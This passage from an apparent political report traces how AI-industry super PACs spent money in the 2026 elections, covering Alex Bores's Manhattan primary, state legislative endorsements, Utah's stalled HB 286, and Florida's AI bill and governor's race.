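Bores used the threat to introduce himself. In a reply that Common Dreams published, he said his opponents were "telling on themselves" if they feared regulation by people who understood their business. He also used the attack in a fundraising appeal, Particle.news reported in *AI-Backed Super PAC Targets N.Y. Lawmaker Behind RAISE Act in First Move*. Many of his donors worked in the AI industry, according to Gioino's *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (2026). In NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, he compared the network's planned $100 million to a venture capital investment by people whose returns "could be trillions".

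The first ad was about AI. It appeared in the second week of December, as Hochul was rewriting the RAISE Act, and argued that the bill would fail to keep people safe. Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, spent nearly $120,000 on it.

The next ad changed the subject to Bores's time at Palantir, which supplies software to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. Think Big put $326,000 into the ad, which ran on television and online in January. It claimed that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE", City & State (2026) reported. That was a damaging charge in a Manhattan Democratic primary. Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter calling the statements "false and defamatory", but Think Big did not back down.

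Bores responded, in a statement carried by the broadcaster KEYT, that he had left Palantir because of the ICE contract, "choosing principle over my career and millions of dollars". He accused the network's backers of profiting from the same contract. The charge of hypocrisy has some force, because Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's founding supporters, co-founded Palantir. But the only disclosed donation from Lonsdale's firm went to the network's Republican arm, and the Democratic arm bought the ad.

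Before any ads had run, Bores told Politico that he expected attacks with little connection to AI policy, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). Fairshake had used the same approach in 2024. In a Gallup poll that NOTUS cited, 80 percent of Americans favored AI safety even if it slowed the technology down, so an ad attacking Bores for regulating AI would have drawn attention to a position most voters supported.

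The spending continued through the spring. Three of the five commercials during breaks in a candidates' debate in early June were about Bores (Izaguirre, 2026, *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated*). He was by then one of five well-known contenders in a field of eight. The others were Micah Lasher, also a state assemblyman; Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy; George Conway, a former Republican lawyer known for attacking Trump; and Nina Schwalbe, a public health researcher.

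Nathan Calvin of the AI safety group Encode said Bores had polled in single digits before Leading the Future entered the race. By June 19, *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026) described Bores and Lasher as the front-runners, citing Emerson College polling.

The timing of the ads is also some evidence of their purpose. By the end of December, when Hochul and the legislature had settled what the law would contain, Think Big had spent less than 2 percent of its eventual total. The rest of the money came too late to change the RAISE Act, so it could only affect whether Bores reached Congress and what other politicians concluded from his experience.

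### What each side spent

Published totals for the race run from $8 million to over $40 million. Most of the differences come from which groups each total includes.

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. Three AI-focused PACs together spent nearly $19 million supporting him, according to Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*. Of that, $13 million came from Jobs and Democracy, the Democratic arm of the rival network Public First, and $285,000 came from Guardrails Alliance, a small super PAC that some OpenAI employees support. That leaves more than $5 million for the third PAC, which was probably the one funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen that City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) lists among Bores's main outside supporters.

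*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) used federal records to put the two networks' combined spending for and against Bores at $21.3 million. Fortune (2026) put the total at $27 million by including the other pro-Bores groups.

| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $8.1 million | Leading the Future, against Bores | Sataua |
| $13 million | Jobs and Democracy, for Bores | Jenkins |
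| About $15 million | Public First, for Bores | Sataua |
| Nearly $19 million | Three AI-focused PACs, for Bores | Jenkins |
| $21.3 million | Leading the Future against Bores and Public First for him | Sledge |
| $27 million | All AI-related groups, for and against Bores | Fortune |
| Over $40 million | All outside spending in the race | Sataua |

The figures are mostly consistent. Adding $8.1 million to Jobs and Democracy's $13 million gives roughly Sledge's total, and adding it to the $19 million gives Fortune's. But the $15 million for Public First is about $2 million too high to match Sledge's total. It may include ads against Lasher, which would help Bores but not appear in federal records as spending on him.

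Fortune attributed the $27 million to two AI companies, which is imprecise because OpenAI itself is not among Leading the Future's disclosed donors. Anthropic gave millions to Public First's nonprofit on condition that the money not be used for elections, Sledge reported. A restricted gift like this can still help fund campaigns, because it can pay for a nonprofit's other work and free the rest of its budget for them.

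AI money heavily favored Bores by any count. Groups supporting him spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future spent against him. At least $13 million of the outside money came from other sources. Part of that was former mayor Michael Bloomberg's support for Lasher, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). Fortune found that no AI company had spent heavily to elect Lasher.

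### The result and the winner

News organizations called the race for Lasher shortly after 10 p.m. on June 23. With 98 percent of ballot scanners reporting, he had 39 percent of the vote and Bores had 35. Schlossberg had 11 percent, Schwalbe 7 and Conway 6.

Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI. He represented the Upper West Side in the Assembly and ran as the most experienced candidate. He had worked for both Nadler and Bloomberg, and both endorsed him, as did Hochul and many of the district's Democratic clubs. Hochul stood beside him at his victory party.

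Lasher was hardly the AI industry's candidate. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reported the same week. In his victory speech, he mentioned protecting children and told the "two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

If Leading the Future wanted a Manhattan representative more favorable to its position on AI, it gained very little. It did keep out of Congress a legislator with a technical background who had made AI his main subject and had shown he could pass a bill. Lasher had co-sponsored the same law but had not led the effort to pass it.

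### Whether the attack worked

The margin was small enough that the ads could have decided the outcome. That would have required moving only about 2% of voters if they all switched from Bores to Lasher, or about 4% if they switched to Schlossberg or the other candidates. Spending $8 million in a single district might have done that, particularly on ads accusing Bores of working for ICE, a charge unwelcome to Democrats.

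But more than twice as much AI money supported Bores, and Lasher had the backing of the retiring congressman, the governor and a billionaire former mayor. A candidate with that support could have won by four points without any AI money in the race, and the vote totals can't separate the effect of the ads from the effect of his backers. If the Palantir ads did beat Bores, they did so by persuading Democrats that he had been too close to a technology company, which is weak evidence that voters reject AI regulation.

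Leading the Future did not claim credit for defeating Bores, its main target. Asked about the defeat, Josh Vlasto told Axios that the network would keep supporting candidates who favored a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took this as an admission. "I think they know they were not responsible for it," he said. A simpler explanation is that the network had endorsed nearly 30 candidates, many with elections still to come, and boasting about Bores would have invited their opponents to make its money a campaign issue.

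Calvin thought the attack had backfired. He said the reaction to it "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Calvin is not neutral, since Encode campaigns for AI safety laws, but Bores's rise from single digits to 35 percent needs some explanation. Jenkins also reported that the spending turned a crowded local primary into national news and raised Bores's profile.

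Part of that rise would probably have happened anyway. Early polls of an open seat mostly measure name recognition, and Bores already represented part of Manhattan's East Side in the Assembly. Public First might also have supported him without the campaign against him, since he wrote the RAISE Act and the group exists to help such candidates. But it is much less likely that it would have spent $13 million or more on him. A state legislator running for Congress for the first time seldom attracts that much money, and the pledge to spend at least $10 million against Bores gave Public First a reason to match it.

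The backlash may have helped Bores while the ads hurt him. The announcement in November cast him as the man the AI industry feared, which brought him attention and money. Voters then saw ads about Palantir and ICE. A candidate could, for example, gain ten points from the backlash and lose three to the ads, finishing far above where he began but still short of winning. This is the most plausible account on the available evidence, though nobody can reliably measure either effect.

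The network's third possible gain was deterring other legislators, which did not depend on the result in Manhattan. Any state legislator considering a strict AI bill now knew that it could bring millions of dollars in ads about an unrelated part of their past. In an article in *The Nation* a week before the vote, Bores himself presented the race as a signal to every other politician about whether anyone could put limits on AI. After he lost, an opinion article in Common Dreams concluded that the network's approach "may be working".

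Public First had entered the race partly to prevent this. Its founder, Brad Carson, told NOTUS that he wanted candidates to stop fearing that "the Death Star is gonna show up at your doorstep" if they took up AI policy. Public First spent heavily to protect Bores, and by the end of June its super PACs had only about $2 million left. Its nonprofit could add more, but a legislator in another state could not count on getting $13 million in support.

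Lasher's victory limits the lesson other politicians can draw from the campaign against Bores. Lasher put his name to the same law and called for a halt to data center construction, yet the network did not campaign against him. A cautious politician might conclude that it is safe to vote for AI rules but risky to lead the effort. If others draw that lesson, it will deter the few legislators willing to write ambitious bills. That effect will be hard to detect because there is no record of bills that were never written.

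Some early evidence suggested the opposite. Axios wrote after the primary that challenging the industry "isn't proving politically toxic". By late October, Sledge was suggesting that this one race had made the AI super PACs less prominent, as they spent little on competitive general election races.

### Bores after the primary

On election night Bores congratulated Lasher and told supporters, "While we came up short, we made a mark that won't soon be forgotten". By August he saw the race as evidence about voters, and he told Jenkins it had shown that an issue people thought minor or latent "is actually at the forefront". He also thought the AI industry had misread the crypto precedent, because crypto matters intensely to a small number of people, while AI is a "broad issue" that affects nearly everyone and moves both donors and voters.

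In September Bores and his former chief of staff, Anna Myers, launched a nonprofit called Who Decides. Gioino reported that it had already raised $10 million and hoped to raise another $20 million in 2027, ahead of the next presidential election. Bores planned for the nonprofit to work through organizations already active in 11 battleground states, rather than outspend Leading the Future, and to try to agree on what he called "a shared floor of an agenda". He was drawing on his experience with the RAISE Act, which had needed a coalition of 55 organizations.

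Bores still described his opponents as a small part of Silicon Valley that wants "no regulation on AI whatsoever". That oversimplifies the position of the network, which had accepted the final version of his law. His claim that 80 percent of Americans want more regulation is also somewhat high. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in early 2026, 65 percent of respondents, including 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little.

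Bores said that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary. Sixteen members of Congress had done so in one week in September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew Washington's attention to AI safety. Their interest may owe more to that week's news than to his campaign. Everyone who had approached him was a Democrat, although he said he would talk to anyone.

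## State legislatures: the endorsed candidates and the defeat in Utah

Leading the Future opposed Bores, a state legislator, in his run for Congress, but it did much less in the state legislatures, although states were writing most of the country's AI law. *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules* (Jenkins, 2025) reported that the network planned at its launch to start in California, Illinois, New York and Ohio, using both state and federal committees. California, Illinois and New York adopted safety laws for the most advanced models. When the network endorsed its first slate of state legislative candidates on April 23, 2026, none of them came from the four states where it had planned to start.

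### The April endorsements

The slate consisted of 18 Republicans in eight states, listed in The Hill's *Pro-AI network Leading the Future wades into first set of state legislative* (2026).

| State | Endorsed |
|---|---|
| Arizona | Rep. Justin Wilmeth |
| Florida | House Speaker Daniel Perez; Reps. Sam Garrison and Fiona McFarland |
| Georgia | Sens. John Albers and Shawn Still |
| Michigan | House Speaker Matt Hall; Reps. Parker Fairbairn, Rylee Linting and Bill G. Schuette |
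| Mississippi | Rep. Jill Ford; Sen. Bart Williams |
| Pennsylvania | Rep. Alec Ryncavage; Sens. Tracy Pennycuick and Greg Rothman |
| Texas | Rep. Trent Ashby, running for the State Senate; Brett Ligon |
| Utah | Sen. Dan McCay |

All but Ligon were sitting legislators, and Republicans held at least one chamber in each of the eight states. Perez and Hall were speakers of their chambers. A speaker can usually keep a bill from coming to a vote, so their goodwill may matter more to the AI industry than the outcome of several ordinary races. Ford and Williams had no regular legislative election in 2026, because Mississippi next elects its legislature in 2027. At least part of the list therefore looks like an effort to build relationships.

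Some of the 18 had worked on AI policy. Wilmeth chaired the Arizona House's committee on AI, and Pennycuick sponsored Pennsylvania laws against malicious deepfakes. Such laws pose little problem for Andreessen Horowitz, the network's largest donor, because its plan would let states regulate harmful uses of AI but would reserve rules for developers to Congress.

The Hill reported that a Democratic slate would follow soon, but in mid-August Jenkins still counted only the 18 Republicans. The three Democrats whose endorsements Axios reported in May were all running for Congress. Through the summer, at least, the network backed both parties in congressional races but only Republicans in state legislative races.

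The network's leaders also described the states' role differently. Zac Moffatt said in April that states "play a critical role in getting this right". In August the network's spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, told Jenkins that AI policy belonged at the federal level and that making it "in piecemeal fashion" across the states made it hard to both protect people and encourage innovation. The statements are compatible if Moffatt meant that friendly legislators should keep state law light until Congress acts, but he did not say that.

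### What the network spent in the states

It is unclear whether the network spent any money on the 18 legislative candidates it endorsed. Jenkins' August survey of AI money in state elections has no figure for any of them. It does have figures for two governor's races. The network pledged $5 million in Florida and spent $800,000 in Kansas supporting Ty Masterson, the president of the State Senate, who won the Republican primary that month.

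Other technology companies were much more active. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the industry's political influence, had counted more than $20 million of AI money in state races, mostly from Meta and Google. Meta's super PACs were prepared to spend $65 million in states including Illinois and California, and Meta and Google together created a $10 million committee for California's legislative races. Leading the Future may have left Illinois and California off its list because Meta was already there, though it has not explained the change.

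Most of the ads in the project's library did not discuss AI. The states that received most of the money included Florida, Georgia and Texas, where the network had endorsed candidates, but not Utah.

### The bill the White House called "unfixable"

In Utah, the network endorsed the opponent of Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from the suburbs south of Salt Lake City who had tried to regulate AI developers. Fiefia had once managed a Google team that helped companies use Google's early AI model. He told the Associated Press that the work left him convinced that large technology companies cared mostly about making money (Riccardi, 2026, *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI*). He entered the Utah House in January 2025, and his first major law will require social media services to let users move their data to rivals.

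In 2026 Fiefia introduced HB 286, the AI Transparency Act. In January he proposed a revised text, which appears in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). Its main requirements applied to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million that had trained a model using at least 10²⁶ calculations. They would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and release summaries of their risk assessments before deploying a new model. A developer running a chatbot with a million monthly users would also have needed a child protection plan if minors were likely to use it. The bill would have protected employees who reported dangers.

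Most of Fiefia's bill resembled New York's amended RAISE Act, with the same revenue threshold, maximum fines and number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe. It gave companies 15 days to report most incidents, compared with 72 hours in New York. It was stricter about the theft of a model, which large developers would have had to report even if nobody was hurt. Its child protection plan also went beyond anything in New York's act.

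A Utah House committee approved the bill unanimously. On February 12 the Republican leader of the State Senate received a one-sentence memo from the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). It said the administration was "categorically opposed" to "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". Axios reported that White House officials were also pressing Fiefia to abandon the bill. According to *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, in the advocacy newsletter Model Republic, they spoke to him several times and told him no change would help.

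The memo contained no reasons, but the main objection was probably to the duties on developers. Two other Utah bills, on nonconsensual deepfakes and on chatbots that simulate relationships, were still advancing in late February (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). The White House's March recommendations to Congress also left states some room to protect children.

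Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, objected to the pressure and said states should lead on AI policy, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). The Republican House speaker, Mike Schultz, said he understood the administration's concerns and that legislators would keep studying the proposal. During the floor debate, Fiefia told the House about a teenager who had died by suicide after using a chatbot. The majority leader, Casey Snider, then moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026).

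Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the Senate instead. UPR's account is more likely to be right, because the law firm Mintz (2026) found the bill still waiting for a House vote two weeks after the memo. The memo went to a senator, which may explain the confusion.

The White House had stopped HB 286 about two months before Leading the Future endorsed anyone in Utah. Riccardi reported that the administration's resistance had also stalled AI bills in Louisiana and Missouri, which are also under Republican control. The network had less reason to pay for legislative races in such states because the White House could stop AI bills there without any election spending.

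### The race in Senate District 18

Fiefia announced his challenge to Dan McCay in 2025, before either the memo or the endorsement (KSL, *This Utah Republican is challenging a longtime GOP lawmaker for a seat*). McCay, an attorney who had served in the legislature since 2012, said Fiefia had agreed to endorse him only a few weeks earlier. Fiefia said he had decided to run at the "last second" (KSL, *2 sitting GOP lawmakers battle each other in Utah Senate primary*).

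Both men were conservatives, and AI was one of the clearer differences between them. McCay told Riccardi he was glad HB 286 had failed, because it "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business". He pointed out that the bill went well beyond child safety, and he was skeptical of "anyone trying to scare society into regulations". Fiefia opened a meeting with Republican activists in April by calling AI "our biggest fight".

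The network endorsed McCay in April, the same month that Fiefia won nearly 59 percent of the delegates at the Republican convention. McCay came within two votes of elimination there, according to KSL's *Here's what to watch for on primary Election Day in Utah*.

There is no sign that Leading the Future spent money to help him. In early June, Deseret News (2026) described the AI super PACs' spending in Utah, all of it in congressional primaries. Public First's Republican arm had spent nearly $880,000 supporting Representative Celeste Maloy, and Think Big had reserved $450,000 of television ads for Ben McAdams, a Democrat. Citation Needed listed spending in only one Utah race, and the amount matches the spending for Maloy. These accounts could have missed a small purchase disclosed only in state filings.

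The network could easily have afforded to spend more. On the day of the primary, Deseret News (2026) reported that another national super PAC, Make Liberty Win, had spent more than $100,000 opposing the president of the Utah Senate. Leading the Future's main account held about 300 times that sum at the end of June, so if the network did stay out, it did so by choice.

The endorsement may even have helped Fiefia. Axios reported that he made a point of attacking AI super PACs and money from technology "oligarchs" during the campaign.

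Fiefia received 7,038 votes, or 69.5 percent, and McCay received 3,088, or 30.5 percent, according to the certified results in the State of Utah's *June 23, 2026 Primary Election Statewide Canvass* (2026). For McCay to win, about one voter in five would have had to switch sides, compared with about one in fifty for Bores in Manhattan. Fiefia won the seat in November.

### Why McCay lost

Local observers gave many explanations for McCay's defeat, and AI was not prominent among them. Damon Cann, a political scientist at Utah State University, thought some voters were still unhappy about McCay's part in redesigning the state flag, while others wanted a change. He also told KUER, in an interview published as *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary*, that Fiefia was popular and already represented some of the same area in the House. The lobbyist Spencer Stokes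 also blamed the flag, which had lost McCay the support of some conservatives.

McCay gave a reporter his own reasons for his defeat the next morning. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026), he cited gas and grocery prices and said the legislature's tax cuts had been too gradual for constituents to feel, while property taxes were rising. He had also sponsored a bill providing about $1 billion in subsidies to bring professional hockey to downtown Salt Lake City, and many of his constituents objected to paying for a project outside the district.

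Fiefia said the issues he heard about most were affordability, "smart growth" and protecting children online. He attributed his victory to "listening" and said many residents wanted a more accessible senator. On AI, he said protecting children "will always resonate with Utahns".

Two other prominent Republican incumbents, Senate President Stuart Adams and Representative Trevor Lee, lost their primaries that night, which suggests that McCay's problems were not unique. In a 2024 survey by the Utah Foundation, a nonpartisan research group, 71 percent of respondents agreed that the state's politicians were too beholden to special interests and ignored the public. Attacks on AI money would have appealed to people with that view, but so would almost any campaign against a long-serving incumbent.

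Anger over a proposed data center contributed to Adams's defeat, but it does not explain McCay's, because a voter who cared only about that issue might have chosen either him or Fiefia. McCay opposed giving developers incentives to build data centers "in a desert". Fiefia wanted a more transparent approval process and would support a data center that brought a clear net benefit.

Low turnout may have increased the margin. Before the vote, the political consultant Taylor Morgan told Deseret News that the race would "come down to turnout" and that Fiefia's supporters might be more likely to vote. Only 29 percent of eligible Republicans voted in Salt Lake County, which cast nearly all the district's votes. The party delegates, who are among the most active Republicans, had preferred Fiefia in April.

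The AI issue probably helped Fiefia by giving a first-term legislator a cause and some national attention, and the child-safety part of his message suited a district full of young families. But he won by 39 points against an incumbent with several other problems, so he would probably have won without it. The race is better evidence that a Republican could defy the Trump administration on AI without Republican primary voters punishing him, though there is no sign that the White House, which had campaigned against his bill, also campaigned against him.

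Fiefia told Axios after the primary that he would keep working on AI in the Senate: "The chamber may change, but the issues and my focus won't." *It's too late for the midterms, but Utah lawmakers want AI out* (Rikard-Bell, 2026) reports that Utah legislators were also planning rules for 2027 on AI in election campaigns. Whether Fiefia could revive HB 286 depended partly on Congress, where a draft House bill included a three-year freeze on state AI laws. He and 202 other state lawmakers had signed a letter opposing the freeze in June.

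### Which authors of AI laws the network opposed

Bores told Riccardi that technology companies were trying to make an example of him. That describes his race well, but if the network routinely punished lawmakers who write AI laws, it should also have opposed other such lawmakers who ran in 2026.

| Lawmaker | Role in AI legislation | Office sought in 2026 | What the network did |
|---|---|---|---|
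| Alex Bores | Wrote New York's RAISE Act | US House | Spent $8.1 million against him |
| Micah Lasher | Co-sponsored the RAISE Act | US House | Did not campaign against him; its ads against Bores may have helped him |
| Scott Wiener | Wrote California's SB 53 | US House | No large campaign against him |
| Manny Rutinel | Co-sponsored Colorado's 2024 AI law | US House | No large campaign against him |
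| Brianna Titone | Co-sponsored Colorado's 2024 AI law | Colorado treasurer | No known involvement |
| Doug Fiefia | Wrote Utah's HB 286, which failed | Utah Senate | Endorsed his opponent; no known spending |

For the congressional candidates, the evidence comes from federal filings. In Citation Needed's breakdown of the network's $37.6 million in independent expenditures, support for candidates and opposition to Bores account for 100 percent. Allowing for rounding, the network could have spent little more than half a million dollars attacking anyone else.

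The rival super PAC Guardrails Alliance used federal data to identify a small part of that remainder, $40,000 spent against Briscoe Cain, a Texas state representative running for Congress. Cain was not known for AI legislation, and the network was spending nearly $600,000 to support another candidate in the same race.

Wiener would have been an obvious target for a network that set out to punish legislators for writing AI laws. Before SB 53, he had written a stricter California bill that Andreessen Horowitz publicly opposed and the governor vetoed in 2024. He then ran for an open House seat in San Francisco, which is as safely Democratic as Manhattan. The network did not attack him on anything like the scale of its campaign against Bores.

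One possible reason is that SB 53 had become acceptable to the industry. Technology lobbyists wanted New York to copy it, while Bores was fighting for a stronger law when the network named him as a target. Another is that Wiener was much better known than Bores had been, so attack ads would have been less likely to shape voters' opinion of him. The network has not explained why it treated the two men differently, and either reason would fit its conduct.

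Rutinel won his Democratic primary for a Colorado House seat, according to the activist group Third Act. Colorado's law was the first broad state law on AI. It covered companies that use AI as well as those that develop it, which made it a clearer example than the RAISE Act of the burdens the industry complained about. Titone ran for a state office, according to Advocates for Trans Equality's list of candidates, so federal records would not necessarily show spending on the race.

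The filings rule out only large direct attacks. A super PAC can also work against a candidate by advertising for an opponent, which federal reports list as support for the opponent. The endorsement of McCay was a mild version of this. But among these six lawmakers, only Bores is known to have faced a paid campaign by the network, and he was the lead author of a strict bill and a candidate for Congress, which would write the national law.

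## Florida: the governor's race and the dispute over a state AI law

Leading the Future's largest known commitment to a state race was in Florida, where it pledged $5 million to help Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman, become governor. This was an unusual choice for a network that mainly wants a federal AI law, but until Congress passes one, the states make most of the rules, and a governor can propose, campaign for, sign or veto them.

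Governor Ron DeSantis had spent months campaigning for a state AI law, but term limits kept him from running again. He had also urged Congress not to override such laws, which mattered because he was a prominent Republican and Republicans were the main supporters of overriding them. His successor would have to choose between taking up his cause and siding with President Trump, according to Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump’s Governor Pick* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg story.

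### What DeSantis proposed

DeSantis announced his "AI Bill of Rights" on December 4, 2025, a week before Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws. *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces Proposal for Citizen Bill of Rights* (Florida Governor's Office, 2025) also describes a plan to stop utilities from charging residents more to support large data centers, deny the centers taxpayer subsidies, and let local governments refuse them.

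Republican state senators turned the AI proposals into a bill, SB 482, and then wrote a second version, SB 2-D, for a special session in April 2026. The table compares DeSantis's announcement with SB 2-D, as summarized in the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026).

| Subject | DeSantis's proposal | April 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Children and chatbots | Parents could read a child's conversations, limit hours and receive warnings | No companion chatbot account for a minor without a parent's consent; consenting parents get controls |
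| Disclosure | Companies tell customers when they are dealing with AI | A notice at the start of a conversation and at least once an hour |
| Personal data | No sale or sharing of identifying information | No sale or disclosure unless the data is de-identified |
| A person's likeness | No use without consent, if tied to harm or a sale | No commercial use of an AI-generated likeness without consent |
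| Government purchases | No Chinese AI tools | Limits on contracts with companies tied to certain foreign governments |
| Therapy and insurance | No AI acting as a licensed therapist; no insurance claim denied by AI alone | Not in the summary |

Most of the debate concerned companion chatbots, which simulate a relationship with the user. Tom Leek, the sponsor of SB 482, said in a Florida Senate release (2026) that these chatbots can make children believe they are talking to a human, and that senators had heard "devastating testimony from parents".

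The bill mainly regulated how companies offer chatbots to the public, and Andreessen Horowitz's own federal plan would leave much of that regulation to the states. Unlike New York's RAISE Act, the bill did not require AI developers to write safety plans or report incidents.

The trade group CCIA still opposed SB 482, saying that a separate Florida law would add to companies' compliance burdens "without delivering clear safety benefits". The complaint about burdens has some basis, since a chatbot company would have had to identify minors and build parental controls to Florida's specifications. The disclosure rules were less unusual, because Colorado, Maine, Texas and Utah had already passed laws requiring companies to tell consumers when they are dealing with AI.

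### How the House stopped the bill

The Florida Senate passed SB 482 by 35 votes to 2 on March 4, 2026. Erin Grall, a Republican who voted against it, had wanted the bill to go further and let parents decide in advance whether a school could give their child an AI teaching tool. The House version never came up in any of its four assigned committees, according to WUSF's *Florida Senate approves 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026). SB 482 died in the House on March 13, according to the official bill history, the Florida Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2025).

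The April version also failed. The Senate passed it 37 to 1 on April 28, but it died in a House subcommittee the next day, according to the Florida Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026).

House Speaker Daniel Perez, a Republican, had explained his opposition in March. "We do believe that the federal government should take care of AI," he told reporters. He expected the White House to act "at the right time" to protect children.

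Leading the Future endorsed Perez on April 23, after the first bill had died and the day before a senator filed the second. Perez had publicly taken his position at least seven weeks earlier, so the endorsement cannot have caused it. The endorsement looks more like a reward, or an investment in a friendly speaker. The network's state slate also included Sam Garrison, whom House Republicans had chosen as their next speaker.

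DeSantis got part of what he wanted on data centers. In May he signed a law requiring large ones to pay all their own energy and water costs, Fortune (2026) reported. The Florida House was therefore willing to regulate the AI industry over utility bills, even though it left chatbots to Congress.

### Two Republican arguments

Trump's case for a national rule was mostly about the burden of state-by-state regulation on companies. In a December 2025 post quoted in LexisNexis' *Trump's One National Rule for AI & More* (2025), he wrote that companies could not seek "50 Approvals" for everything they wanted to do. A Republican who accepts that argument has a reason to hold back even a popular bill, because it is hard to tell California to wait for Congress while Florida writes its own law. Perez's position was consistent with that reasoning and kept the House in line with the president.

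When he announced his proposal, DeSantis argued that Congress should not take the power to regulate AI from the states, according to WUWF's *DeSantis proposes Florida AI bill of rights* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *DeSantis Amplifies Warning on ‘Real Perils’ of AI, Data Centers* (2026) reported that he continued to resist Trump's effort in his final state-of-the-state address. Defending states' rights is an old conservative position, and here it also let Republicans support protections for children that the federal government had not provided.

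Both arguments had weaknesses. Perez was asking Florida parents to rely on federal protections that did not exist in March and that Congress had still not passed by the election. California and New York could also use the right DeSantis was defending to pass laws that many Republicans disliked.

The lopsided Senate votes suggest that most elected Republicans in Florida were comfortable with a state law, but the votes may overstate support for one. By April, senators knew the House was likely to block the bill, so they could vote to protect children with little risk of defying the White House.

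### The money and where it appears

Leading the Future announced its $5 million pledge in February 2026. Its first-quarter federal filing shows a $3 million transfer to American Mission Florida, a new state political committee. WUSF's *Sarasota’s property appraiser is moving millions from AI moguls* (2026) reported that the transfer, made on March 4, was the committee's only funding as of April, and that the committee had put $2 million toward ads for Donalds.

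Bill Furst, the property appraiser of Sarasota County, chaired the committee, which listed a Staples store in Tallahassee as its address. Furst had no evident ties to the AI industry and did not respond to reporters, so his role remains unexplained.

The spending is easy to miss because it is split between two disclosure systems. Leading the Future reports to the FEC, and its filings show the money it sent to Florida. American Mission Florida is registered with the state, and its ads for a governor's race do not count as federal independent expenditures. In July, OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, put the network's federal spending at $23.5 million, a total that did not include the Florida committee. *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report reprinted by WYSU, mentioned the committee separately.

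Florida limits donations to candidates but not to political committees. Aubrey Jewett, a political scientist at the University of Central Florida, told WUSF that committees often pass money to one another, which he called "a form of political money laundering". In this case the money was easy to trace, because American Mission Florida's records show one donor and federal filings name that donor's funders.

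Some of the money went to a Tampa television station. Federal Communications Commission records show that the station received about $63,000 for 15-second ads between early March and early April, and a similar amount for 30-second ads, according to Jacksonville Today's *As AI grows, so does its influence on Florida politics* (2026). Leading the Future did not answer the news outlet's question about the remaining $2 million. None of the $20 million that the lead committee transferred in the second quarter went to Florida, since Axios reported that Think Big and American Mission received $10 million each. It is unclear whether the rest of the pledge arrived.

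The Miami Herald's *Trump-endorsed Byron Donalds splits with the president on AI policy* (2026) reported in June that Donalds had "received at least $5 million" from the network. That figure matches the pledge, but the documented amount is $3 million, and it went to a committee supporting Donalds, not to his campaign.

Other donors gave far more. Jeff Yass, an investor whose fortune is tied to TikTok's parent company, gave $7.5 million to a PAC backing Donalds, according to *The TikTok billionaire bankrolling Byron Donalds* (Yee, 2026). In June the campaign said it had raised $81.1 million, the conservative site BizPac Review (2026) reported. The network's $3 million equals less than 4 percent of that.

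### Two AI networks behind one candidate

Public First, which had spent heavily to protect Alex Bores from Leading the Future in New York, also supported Donalds. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, began advertising for him in mid-July. By mid-August, Public First's and Leading the Future's networks had each spent more than $2 million on ads, according to the ad-tracking firm AdImpact.

Leading the Future's ads told Republican voters that Trump had endorsed Donalds and did not mention AI. Public First's ad praised Donalds for "standing with Florida and against Washington" to protect children from AI's harms. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesperson, said Donalds understood that the state's future depended on "embracing American innovation". Chris Stewart, a former Utah congressman who leads Public First's Republican super PAC, said Donalds had been "unequivocal" that states should have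 a role.

Donalds had given both sides some grounds for their claims. Insurance Journal reported that he had endorsed a light federal standard in private conversations and questionnaires. But on June 1, three months after the network's transfer, he said in Miami that he had a "slight disagreement" with Trump and that "the states do need to lead" in regulating AI because Congress was too slow. The same day, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT, according to Latin Times' *Trump's Pick for Florida Governor Byron Donalds Breaks With Him on AI* (2026).

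Donalds also wanted people to be able to stop others from using their name or image in AI-generated content, as DeSantis had proposed. He suggested that Florida could work with Texas and Tennessee, and said he did not want California "leading the way". He did not say whether the House should have passed DeSantis's bill, but promised that if he won, "We're gonna look at that policy again next year."

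His statements can be reconciled if he wants Congress to regulate the models and states to protect children and personal likenesses. He never drew that line clearly, which allowed two opposed networks to pay for his ads. Bela Sullivan of Issue One, which works to reduce the influence of money in politics, explained their spending more simply. She said the networks "agree money gets you in the room," whatever their differences on policy.

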